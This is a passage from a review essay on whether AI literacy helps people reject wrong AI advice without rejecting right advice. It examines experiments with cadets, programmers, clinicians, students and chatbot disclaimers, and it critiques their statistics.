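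If AI background affects reliance because people understand AI, it should matter less when the same advice comes from a human analyst. If it matters just as much, the index may be measuring something more general, such as confidence or willingness to change one's mind. The rounds with a human analyst could have helped test this, but Horowitz and Kahn ran their background models only on the rounds with AI advice.

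### West Point cadets and the same task

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. This time they analysed wrong advice separately, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against the picture.

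The cadets had a stronger background in AI than the public, with an average index score of 0.41 against 0.25 and a knowledge score nearly twice as high. After adjusting for other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public.

The index of AI background does not account for the cadets' advantage. In the same model, it did not significantly predict whether people followed wrong advice, and its coefficient was close to zero. The model includes the index only as a linear term, though, so it could miss an inverted-U relationship. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the comparison group, but the practice score was not a significant predictor either. They had military training and expected to use such systems in their careers, while the comparison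 group came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the difference.

The evidence on correct advice is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report similar rates of "algorithm aversion", 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that the cadets were no more willing to accept correct advice. They say they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But their counts add up to 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519 and 702 × 5 × 0.45 ≈ 1,580). The counts therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the first answer. If so, a cadet whose first answer was right, who saw the AI agree and who kept the answer would have been counted as averse to algorithms.

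Without a usable figure for right advice, we cannot calculate how well the cadets told right advice from wrong. Across all rounds with advice from either the AI or the human analyst, the cadets changed their answers 14% of the time, compared with 23% for the comparison group. The cadets may therefore have resisted wrong advice partly because they were reluctant to change any answer.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as well tested, while the comparison group hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust, and trusting a well-tested adviser more would be sensible in real life. But the advice in the experiment was right or wrong at random, so the description could not help anyone spot an error.

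### Programmers and invented column names

Leffrang and colleagues designed their programming experiment to test whether AI literacy helps people reject an LLM's bad code without rejecting its good code. They submitted it as a registered report. According to BISE's *Registered Reports* page, the journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect data, which makes it harder for them to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

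The plan in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* called for at least 550 people in the United States who reported having programming skills. A summary of the paper by the AI vendor OwnYourAI gives the final number as 542. Participants first completed an AI literacy scale by Weber and colleagues, and their average score was the measure of literacy. They then did three Python tasks. For each task, they wrote their own code, saw GitHub Copilot's code, and could revise their answer. Afterwards they learned what percentage of hidden tests each version had passed.

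Everyone received good code in the first and third tasks. In the second, one group received code with invented column names, which failed the tests. Participants had a picture of the data, so they could check the names against it. The third task showed whether a bad experience made people reject good advice.

The April 2025 version of *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* reports the main result, that programmers with higher AI literacy took less advice, "especially while receiving bad advice, but not exclusively". According to OwnYourAI's summary, the overall reduction was 3.5% for each standard deviation of AI literacy. The summary gives no usable figure for the additional reduction when the advice was bad, which matters most here.

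Literate programmers cut back more on bad code than on good code, so they were better at telling the two apart, but they also used less of the good code. In signal detection theory, this means that both d′ (discrimination) and c (general mistrust) went up. Leffrang and colleagues seem to have adjusted their view accordingly. In their plan, they promised a perspective on "beneficial mistrust", but in the 2025 abstract they refer to "beneficial and detrimental mistrust", and they added a question mark to the title.

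Whether the literate programmers did better overall would depend on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that greater literacy reduces the use of good advice by 2 percentage points and of bad advice by 5. If half of 100 answers are bad, a literate user avoids 2.5 errors and loses 1 good answer. If only 10 are bad, the same user avoids 0.5 errors and loses 1.8 good answers, which is worthwhile only if an accepted error does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a lost good answer.

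Leffrang and colleagues' measure of advice-taking may also miss some good judgement. They calculated how far a participant's code had moved towards Copilot's by averaging three measures of textual similarity, one comparing characters, one counting words and one estimating meaning. In their example, the bad code differs from the good code only in having three extra column names. Someone who copied the bad code and deleted those names would have handled it perfectly, but would still score as having taken most of the advice. This may be one reason why, according to OwnYourAI's summary, bad advice reduced advice-taking by only 5.6% in the second task.

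The same summary reports a larger drop, of 9.4%, in the third task, when the advice was good again. By then participants had seen Copilot's test results, so one bad answer seems to have made them less willing to use the good advice that followed. Leffrang and colleagues had predicted that AI-literate programmers would be more willing than others to accept the good code in this task, but the 2025 abstract doesn't mention such a difference. According to OwnYourAI's summary, AI-literate programmers explained the failure better, and one remarked that the AI "didn't know the variable names". Less literate participants more often blamed Copilot's general ability. Correctly explaining an error may therefore not be enough to make people use the next piece of good advice.

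Leffrang and colleagues planned to adjust for programming skill, using three questions about participants' programming background and the test results from their first attempts. This makes it less likely that AI-literate participants did better only because they were better programmers. The researchers also planned to adjust for trust and distrust in generative AI, which is more questionable. Literacy may reduce advice-taking partly by lowering trust, and adjusting for trust would then remove part of the effect.

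Leffrang (2025), in *Imperfections of Machine Learning*, a dissertation that includes this experiment, concludes that AI literacy can be associated with algorithm aversion "in non-linear ways". If so, a single figure such as 3.5% is only a rough average, and the difference between novices and moderately literate programmers may differ from that between moderately literate programmers and experts.

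### Clinicians unfamiliar with machine learning

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on antidepressants in which 220 clinicians read descriptions of patients with major depression. Some descriptions came with a treatment recommendation from a machine-learning system, sometimes with an explanation. Seeing the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the clinicians' treatment choices, measured by whether they matched the consensus of expert psychopharmacologists.

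According to the plan for *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, clinicians in this experiment who described themselves as unfamiliar with AI were seven times more likely to align their decisions with its recommendations. This can be a ratio of percentages only if the familiar clinicians followed the recommendations less than about 14% of the time, since seven times any higher rate would exceed 100%. It may instead be a ratio of odds. If familiar clinicians followed 30% of recommendations, seven times the odds would mean 75% for unfamiliar ones, which is still a very large difference but much smaller than "seven times more likely" suggests.

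The claim also covers alignment with recommendations in general, right or wrong. A clinician who knew little about machine learning might have followed everything, including good advice that a more familiar colleague rejected. The clinicians also described their own familiarity, and those more familiar with machine learning may have differed from the others in specialty, age or knowledge of antidepressants. The comparison suggests that less familiar clinicians were more deferential, but it does not show that they had worse judgement or that learning about AI would have changed what they did.

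### Subject knowledge as a rival explanation

Knowing the subject can protect people from wrong advice even if they know nothing about AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants who misidentified every practice aircraft switched their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. That gap is about as large as the whole rise and fall in switching along the AI background index. However, the practice score is a crude measure of skill, since the average participant got 2.65 out of 5, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

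An experiment in radiology is a stronger test because its participants differed in expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, to build confidence in the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

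| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced group gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced group. This is what one would expect if the experts were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, since a general dislike of AI advice should also have lowered their accuracy when the suggestions were right. Their experience was in reading mammograms, so their advantage probably came from knowing what a suspicious mammogram looks like. Even so, they gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

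Sánchez cautions that these effects may not be the same size in screening clinics. The AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings. The figures are also based on final ratings, so they do not show what each radiologist would have said alone. A very experienced radiologist may have examined the AI's suggestion critically or formed a firm opinion before considering it. In the datasets Berger and colleagues analysed, people who were more skilled at a task were not better at judging disagreements with the AI.

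A newer experiment found even more striking percentages, but from very few decisions. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to judge from real case records whether children had autism. For two of their four cases, the clinicians had a tool that highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. The tool used a small language model trained to label text, not a chatbot. None of the clinicians had any formal education in AI. When the tool was wrong, clinicians still in training were right 0% of the time, compared with 66.67% for those who had finished training.

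These percentages, together with the overall accuracy, imply 0 correct decisions out of 4 and 4 out of 6. When the tool was right, the trainees scored 68.75% and the fully trained clinicians 56.25%. So the more experienced group may have been better at rejecting wrong suggestions but gained little from right ones. The interaction between training and the tool's correctness was statistically significant (p = .031), but one or two different decisions could have changed these results considerably. Leroy and colleagues recommend AI literacy training to reduce automation bias, although their experiment compared levels of medical training.

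To compare the two explanations directly, researchers need to measure AI knowledge and subject knowledge in the same people. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, with 50 undergraduates who had some Python experience. The students worked on 14 programming problems, each with a chatbot recommendation. The researchers wrote these recommendations in advance and made 6 of them wrong, with mistakes such as incorrect loop conditions or missing parentheses. GPT-3.5, a now old LLM, answered follow-up questions.

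Before the tasks, the students rated their own programming literacy on six statements and their AI literacy on four. The AI literacy statements covered basic principles, suitable uses, risks and biases, and effective prompting. Students with higher programming literacy rejected right advice less often (r = −.44) and handled more recommendations correctly overall (r = .37). AI literacy did not correlate significantly with rejecting right advice or with accepting wrong advice.

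Subject knowledge looks like the better predictor here, but neither programming literacy nor any other measure taken before the tasks significantly predicted overreliance. Pitts and colleagues call programming literacy a protective factor against flawed recommendations, yet their clearest evidence is that students with more of it accepted more good code. If those students accepted no more wrong advice, they were better at telling good advice from bad. But with 50 students, only correlations stronger than about .28 reach significance, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest link between overreliance and either kind of literacy.

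The literacy measures were also self-ratings. The studies comparing self-ratings with test scores suggest that students' answers to four statements about their own AI literacy may reveal little about what they know. Students may judge their programming ability more accurately, since courses and failed programs give them regular feedback on it. This could partly explain why programming literacy was the better predictor.

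People with substantial training in AI can still be misled. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from an LLM. For a randomly chosen half, the suggestions in three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether, or how much, the programme reduced the effect of the errors.

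In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, incorrect advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy about as much when it was attributed to an AI as when the same advice was attributed to a human expert. If people follow wrong advice mainly because they are unsure of the answer, knowing how AI works will help only if it leads them to check the advice and they know enough about the subject to find the error.

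## Whether AI-literate users can tell how well they are doing

Someone who feels sure of an answer has little reason to check it. AI literacy could therefore reduce uncritical acceptance by making people better judges of their own AI-assisted work, or increase it by making them overconfident. Psychologists call the match between how well people think they did and how well they actually did *metacognitive accuracy*. A student who got 13 of 20 questions right but believes they got 17 right has overestimated their score by four.

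*Metacognitive sensitivity* is the ability to feel more confident about one's right answers than about one's wrong ones. A student who is 65% confident in every answer and gets 13 out of 20 right has estimated their total correctly, but can't tell which seven answers are wrong. People who overestimate their total check too few answers, while poor sensitivity leads people to recheck answers that were already right and miss the ones that need correcting.

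AI could plausibly make it harder for users to tell how well they are doing. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant, fluent answers weaken the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially among novices. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) adds that learners who practise with support tend to overestimate how much they understand when they later work without it.

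### Logic problems with ChatGPT

The best-known evidence comes from *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), a preprint whose final version appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. Participants worked through 20 multiple-choice logic problems from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which they had to prompt at least once per problem. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had answered correctly and completed SNAIL, a 31-item self-rating of AI literacy.

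The second study added a group without AI and promised a small bonus for accurate estimates.

| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT helped the participants in the first study. In an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues, 3,543 people averaged 9.45 on the same problems without AI. The participants in the first study still did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone (13.65). They estimated their own scores at 16.5 on average, but none of them scored above 16.

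Their estimates of ChatGPT's ability may explain much of this. After the task, they guessed that it would have solved almost 18 problems on its own, about four too many. This average includes a few impossible guesses above 20, but it is similar in subgroups without them. Someone who believes this and copies ChatGPT's answers will expect a high score. Of the 246 participants, 145 said they had relied on it heavily, and about three quarters of the prompts in the chat logs were little more than copies of the problems.

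Participants were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. In the first study, their average confidence was 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

However, the people without AI in the second study overestimated their scores just as much, and their equivalent sensitivity figure was 61%. So the second study does not show that ChatGPT made people worse at judging their own performance. Fernandes and colleagues had found about twice as much bias among ChatGPT users as in Jansen's sample, but that difference did not reappear when they recruited their own comparison group.

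The size of the overestimate also depends on the model. GPT-4o, released in 2024, got about a third of these problems wrong. If a newer model solved nearly all of them, a user who copied every answer and estimated their score at 17 out of 20 would be underestimating it.

### How self-rated literacy relates to overestimation

The table shows how each part of SNAIL correlated with participants' self-assessment and performance. Each cell gives the first study's result, then the second's, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

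| Part of SNAIL | Overestimation of score | Average confidence | Metacognitive sensitivity | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | .21* / .20* | .13* / .21* | −.10 / −.21* | −.06 / −.04 |
| Critical appraisal | .10 / .14* | .25* / .14* | .03 / −.12 | .06 / .08 |
| Practical application | .05 / .09 | .24* / .22* | .05 / −.15* | .06 / .12 |

The second study replicates the general overestimation and the literacy result. In both studies, people who rated their technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their scores more. Overestimation was significantly linked to self-rated critical appraisal only in the second study, and to self-rated practical application in neither. Higher ratings on all three parts of AI literacy were associated with higher confidence in both studies.

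These effects are small. A correlation of .2 means that technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Given the spread of the scores, someone one standard deviation above average in technical understanding would overestimate their score by about 0.7 problems more than the average participant.

The correlations with sensitivity matter more for checking, because sensitivity is how well people can tell which answers to doubt. In the second study, people with higher self-rated technical understanding tended to be less sensitive (a correlation of −.21). This would be more worrying than the overestimation if it held up, but the first study found only a weak, non-significant link in the same direction.

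SNAIL scores were unrelated to actual logic scores, so people with higher self-rated AI literacy overestimated more because they gave higher estimates. Knowing more about AI may have made them overconfident. But SNAIL is a self-rating, and such ratings barely correlate with scores on AI literacy tests. People who rate themselves generously will tend to overrate both their knowledge of AI and their logic score, which would produce this correlation even if knowledge had no effect. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with limited knowledge may overrate their expertise.

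Giving the SNAIL questionnaire to the group without AI would have tested this explanation. If people in that group who rated their AI literacy highly also overestimated their scores, the link would have little to do with using AI. But only the ChatGPT users in the second study filled in the questionnaire. They did so after working on the problems, so some may have rated their AI skills highly because they thought the session had gone well. A knowledge test taken before the task would have avoided both difficulties.

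### Whether literate users trust AI more blindly

Press coverage turned this finding into a claim about trust. Live Science's *The more that people use AI* reported that everyone trusted the chatbot's answers too much, especially the most experienced AI users. But SNAIL does not measure how often people use AI, and the correlations concern people's estimates of their own scores. Two people could accept the same 20 answers from ChatGPT, then guess that they had got 14 and 18 right. The second person would be more overconfident without having accepted any more errors.

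The researchers' university was more careful on this point. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* applies the remark that people "blindly trusted the system" to users in general. But the misreading has some basis in the published paper. RealKM Magazine's *AI is changing the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2025) reproduces an adapted version of one of the paper's tables, with a row saying that AI-literate users tend to rely on and trust AI output too much. The preprint's version of the table has no such row, and its correlations do not support the statement.

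The scores are, if anything, weak evidence against the idea that people with high self-rated AI literacy followed ChatGPT more blindly. ChatGPT solved about 68% of the problems and unaided people solved fewer than half, so participants who followed it more blindly should usually have scored higher. People with high self-rated literacy did not score higher. The evidence is weak because most participants' scores were close to ChatGPT's own. Researchers would need acceptance rates for right and wrong answers at each level of literacy to settle the question.

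### The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger comparison

In the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, the least able people overestimate their performance most, while the most able tend to underestimate theirs. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the effect disappeared when people used ChatGPT.

The raw scores don't obviously show this. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring by 1.7, and the difference was significant in both studies. But a group chosen for its low scores includes people who were merely unlucky, and bad luck also makes an estimate look too high. Fernandes and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which a person's estimate depends on

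(skill + bias) / σ

If σ is 1, everyone's estimate is off by the same amount on the model's scale. If σ is above 1, estimates rise more slowly than skill, so the weakest performers overestimate most, which is the Dunning–Kruger pattern. The value of σ was 1.78 for Jansen's participants and 1.01 for the first study's ChatGPT users. In the second study, it was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it, but this difference is less clear because the uncertainty ranges overlap.

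ChatGPT may also have hidden the effect by bringing everyone's scores closer together. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have made people equally skilled without making them any more aware of how well they were doing.

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) rejects the popular idea that AI simply strengthens the Dunning–Kruger effect. He argues for separating a person's output, their understanding, their estimate of their own ability, and the accuracy of that estimate. In his account, AI improves output much more than understanding, and people then judge themselves by the output. He cites an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an LLM's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

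Koch's distinction between output and understanding is useful, because a user may submit excellent work without being able to find the error in it. His prediction that people will judge their own performance less accurately, or no more accurately, when they use AI is less well supported. His central evidence is the work of Fernandes and colleagues, whose second study found about the same overestimation with and without ChatGPT. That supports only the prediction that accuracy will fail to improve, not that it will get worse.

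Aalto University describes the literacy finding as a "reversal" of the Dunning–Kruger effect. But that effect relates people's skill at a task to their estimate of how they did on it, and SNAIL does not measure skill at logic problems. And if many of those who rated their technical understanding highly knew little, the finding would look more like the original effect than its reverse.

### When overconfidence leads people to ignore good advice

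Overconfidence can also make people rely on AI too little. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered logic questions alone, then saw an AI's advice and answered again. Each of the two batches had six questions, and the AI was right on four of them. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

In the first batch, people who overestimated their performance switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who judged themselves accurately. Their final answers were also less accurate (45% against 61%). He et al. conclude that overestimating one's own ability leads to under-reliance. But under-reliance could also cause people to be classed as overestimating themselves. The AI was right more often than most participants, so people who ignored it scored lower, and a low score makes any given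 estimate more likely to count as an overestimate.

This result is compatible with the ChatGPT findings, since overconfidence in oneself reduces reliance on AI, while overconfidence in the AI increases it. Participants in the ChatGPT experiment thought they would have solved about 12 problems alone and that ChatGPT would have solved almost 18, which gave them a reason to follow it.

Between the two batches of questions, He and colleagues gave about half of their participants a tutorial designed to correct their view of their own skill. These participants answered four more questions and were then shown the right answers, along with an explanation of any mistakes they had made. The AI's advice was wrong on two of the four questions, so the tutorial also showed them that the AI could make mistakes. Among the 87 people who had misjudged how well they did on the first batch and then took the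 tutorial, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

| Behaviour when the first answer differed from the AI's | Overestimators, before and after | Underestimators, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 31% → 36% | 47% → 48% |
| Final answer was right | 27% → 41% | 68% → 44% |

The tutorial did not significantly change how often either group switched. The overestimators chose somewhat better afterwards, though the improvement just missed He and colleagues' strict significance threshold (p = .013 against .0125). The underestimators chose much worse, which He and colleagues suggest may be because learning how able they were made them feel superior to the AI.

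Luck is a simpler explanation for both changes. People who underestimate their score on six questions often do so because they made lucky guesses, and people who overestimate it have often been unlucky. Both groups' scores would move towards the average in the next batch even without a tutorial, which would make their self-assessments look more accurate. Comparing everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't avoids this problem. When He and colleagues made that comparison, they found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance in the second batch.

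### Whether people notice what the AI contributed

Using AI can also raise people's confidence in themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In one of their two experiments, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive either a plan from GPT-4 or no advice. Those who received the plan became more confident in the AI and in their own planning.

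In the other experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's plan. The researchers had secretly removed a key step from it. That step appeared in 15% of the plans by people who looked at the advice and in 30% of the plans by those who declined it. Participants' confidence did not predict whether they included the step. But people who asked for advice were less confident planners to begin with, so they might have left it out anyway. The advice seems to have been worth taking overall, since plans written with it covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans written without it.

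People who used generative AI more often kept slightly closer to the text it produced (r = .16). Familiarity was linked to reliance, but copying from a mostly good plan is not necessarily overreliance. Colombatto and colleagues did not measure AI literacy.

*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) measured students' AI literacy and their acceptance of AI errors. In the experiment, 342 students at one Chinese university answered 24 short questions on reasoning, data and the credibility of claims. After giving a first answer, two thirds of the students could discuss each question with GPT-5.4, whose recommendation was wrong a third of the time. Students then rated how much the AI had influenced them.

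Students with ordinary access to the chatbot accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations and tended to underestimate its influence on their answers. Another group first had to write down their own reason for an answer, which part of the chatbot's explanation rested on evidence, and what would make them reject it. This group accepted 39.7% of the wrong recommendations, and their sense of the chatbot's influence matched their behaviour more closely.

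Students who rated their AI literacy higher accepted fewer wrong recommendations, while those who had used AI more accepted more. Based on Ren's coefficients, an acceptance rate of 62% would fall to about 57% with one standard deviation more literacy and rise to about 66% with one standard deviation more use. Students who rated their literacy higher also judged the AI's influence on them more accurately, and they were not significantly more confident. This contrasts with the overestimation among ChatGPT users with high SNAIL scores. Ren's six literacy questions covered evaluating AI output, spotting unsupported claims and knowing AI's limits. These skills may help people notice the AI's influence more than the technical understanding, measured by SNAIL, that went with overestimation.

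But Ren's figures are inconsistent. If students with ordinary access gave the AI's answer 59% of the time, as Ren reports, the reported rates of wrong advice and its acceptance would put their final accuracy at about 51% at most, yet Ren reports 72.4%. At least one of these numbers must be wrong or wrongly defined. Ren also gives no corresponding coefficient for correct recommendations, so the more literate students may simply have been warier of everything the chatbot recommended.

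## Randomised tests of short tutorials and warnings

Ren's more AI-literate students accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but not necessarily because of their literacy. To find out whether teaching improves judgement, researchers have to choose at random who gets taught. If the taught and untaught groups are large enough, they will be similar in education, skill and motivation, so a clear difference in how they treat AI output probably comes from the teaching.

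A trial also has to measure how people respond to correct AI output, because a tutorial or warning may only make them warier of all AI output. Several of the trials below did not measure this.

These trials tested short texts, instructions and warnings, which a school or company could easily give to everyone. The researchers generally measured the effect within the same session, so even a successful trial wouldn't show that the lesson lasted.

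### Early results in favour of short texts

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, describe two earlier experiments. Chiang and Yin (2021) gave people a short written warning that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data, and this significantly reduced overreliance. Morrill and Noetel (2023) tested a five-minute text on AI literacy and reported that it reduced both overreliance and under-reliance. The second result would be more impressive, because people who had only become warier would have rejected more correct advice. But Puppart and Aru give no sample sizes, error rates or effect sizes for either experiment. They also point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from an LLM.

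Learning about AI can also make people use it more, as it did in the experiment by Pinski and colleagues. That was sensible because the AI mostly helped, and Chiang and Yin's participants were probably also sensible to use AI less when it was given unfamiliar data. A better test gives the same people both right and wrong answers from one system.

### Estonian pupils and a four-minute text

Puppart and Aru tested a short tutorial in October 2024 with 36 final-year pupils at Estonian high schools. All of them read a brief introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. A randomly chosen group of 19 then also read about how it predicts the next word, how to write prompts, and where it goes wrong, with tips for using it and screenshots of real mistakes. This group spent 4.3 minutes reading on average, compared with 0.9 minutes for the other 17.

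The pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles from a competition for children about four years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of a solution by GPT-4o, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Pupils decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer and, if they declined, chose from four other answers.

| Measure | Pupils who read the full text | Pupils who read only the introduction |
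|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.15 | −0.51 |
| ChatGPT answers handled correctly, out of 8 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The last three rows are approximate because they are calculated from group averages. For the pupils who read the full text, d′ = z(0.632) − z(0.487) = 0.336 − (−0.033) = 0.37. For the others, d′ = z(0.809) − z(0.559) = 0.874 − 0.148 = 0.73. The full text made pupils more sceptical (c moved up towards zero) but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their under-reliance was 36.8%, against 19.1% in the other group.

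The evidence for greater scepticism (c) is fairly good, but the apparent loss of discrimination (d′) could easily be due to chance. Both measures differ by about 0.36 between the groups. If we treat every decision as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.16 for c and 0.31 for d′.

The effect on overreliance is uncertain too. The trial had so few pupils that it could reliably detect only an effect of nearly one standard deviation, and the observed effect was a quarter of that size. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Puppart and Aru report a p-value of .236, which appears to be one-sided, since their t-statistic of −0.73 gives about .47 in a two-sided test. Neither value is significant. The trial didn't show that the text reduced overreliance, but its results are too imprecise to support the paper's title, which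 states that it doesn't.

Another weakness is that Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils for reading the intervention text in under 30 seconds. If they applied this rule only to the group that received the text, as the wording suggests, they removed impatient pupils from only one group. That should have made the text look more effective than it was, so the exclusion can't explain the disappointing result.

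Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains the rise in under-reliance, because aversion should also have reduced overreliance. But overreliance may have fallen. If the text had changed only the pupils' response bias and left their d′ at 0.73, overreliance would have fallen from 56% to about 42%. The observed figure was 49%, and the trial was too small to distinguish this from either 56% or 42%.

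The pupils' decision times can be interpreted in a similar way, as pupils who took longer seem to have been more likely to reject an answer whether or not it was right. Those who spent longer on wrong answers accepted fewer of them (r = −.41), and those who spent longer on right answers rejected more of them (r = .35). Puppart and Aru take the first correlation as a sign that slow thinking protects against overreliance. In any case, the text didn't make pupils take longer to decide.

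Knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes did not help pupils much if they couldn't solve the puzzle themselves. Across both groups, pupils rejected wrong answers 69 times but then chose the right one only 22 times. That is 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Half of ChatGPT's answers in this trial were wrong, which favours scepticism. If the same acceptance rates applied to 100 answers of which only 10 were wrong, pupils who had read the full text would accept 0.7 fewer wrong answers than the others and reject 16 more correct ones. They would then have to work out each rejected answer themselves or go without it.

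### Disclaimers attached to every answer

Most chatbot users will see a one-line disclaimer but never read a four-page introduction. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested such a disclaimer with about 400 American crowdworkers, randomly divided into four groups. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

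One group saw the advice alone, and another saw it followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and added that the chatbot might not know the full context. The table covers only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, advice is "right" if it would have improved the estimate, and "accepting" advice means moving more than halfway towards it. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the acceptance rates.

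| Task and advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Logic, with disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Jars, plain advice | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Jars, with disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer seems to have led people to accept less wrong advice and, if anything, slightly more right advice. On the jars, people accepted less of both kinds and were no better at telling them apart. When acceptance was defined more loosely or more strictly, the disclaimer group was somewhat better at telling them apart on the jars, but the difference was not significant.

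The result on the logic questions is promising but weakly supported. Bo and colleagues judged each intervention by the ratio of correct to incorrect advice that participants accepted, and the disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04). This was the only significant improvement among twelve such comparisons, so it may well be due to chance. It also comes from only two questions, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the accuracy of participants' final answers.

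In the same experiment, participants who used LLMs more often rated the advice as more accurate and helpful, but they did not rely on it differently. A survey of attitudes alone would have suggested that frequent users were more trusting.

ChatGPT's own warning that it can make mistakes has been less effective. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) randomly assigned medical students to see the warning or not while they used ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning. According to Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, the warning did not change how much of ChatGPT's diagnostic advice the students took. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review of this research that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they examined.

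Many users may learn nothing new from such a warning. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents mostly knew already that generative AI can err. They disliked vague phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred direct requests to "double-check for accuracy", but people who prefer such a request may still ignore it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) links disclaimers to overconfidence, but its evidence is a survey of 52 people who rated their own trust, and it did not measure whether they had read the disclaimer.

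Repetition could weaken even a good disclaimer. Bo and colleagues warn of *alarm fatigue*, in which people learn to ignore a warning that appears whether or not anything is wrong. Their participants saw the disclaimer only four times, while someone who uses a chatbot at work might see such a warning thousands of times a year.

### Instructions to stay sceptical

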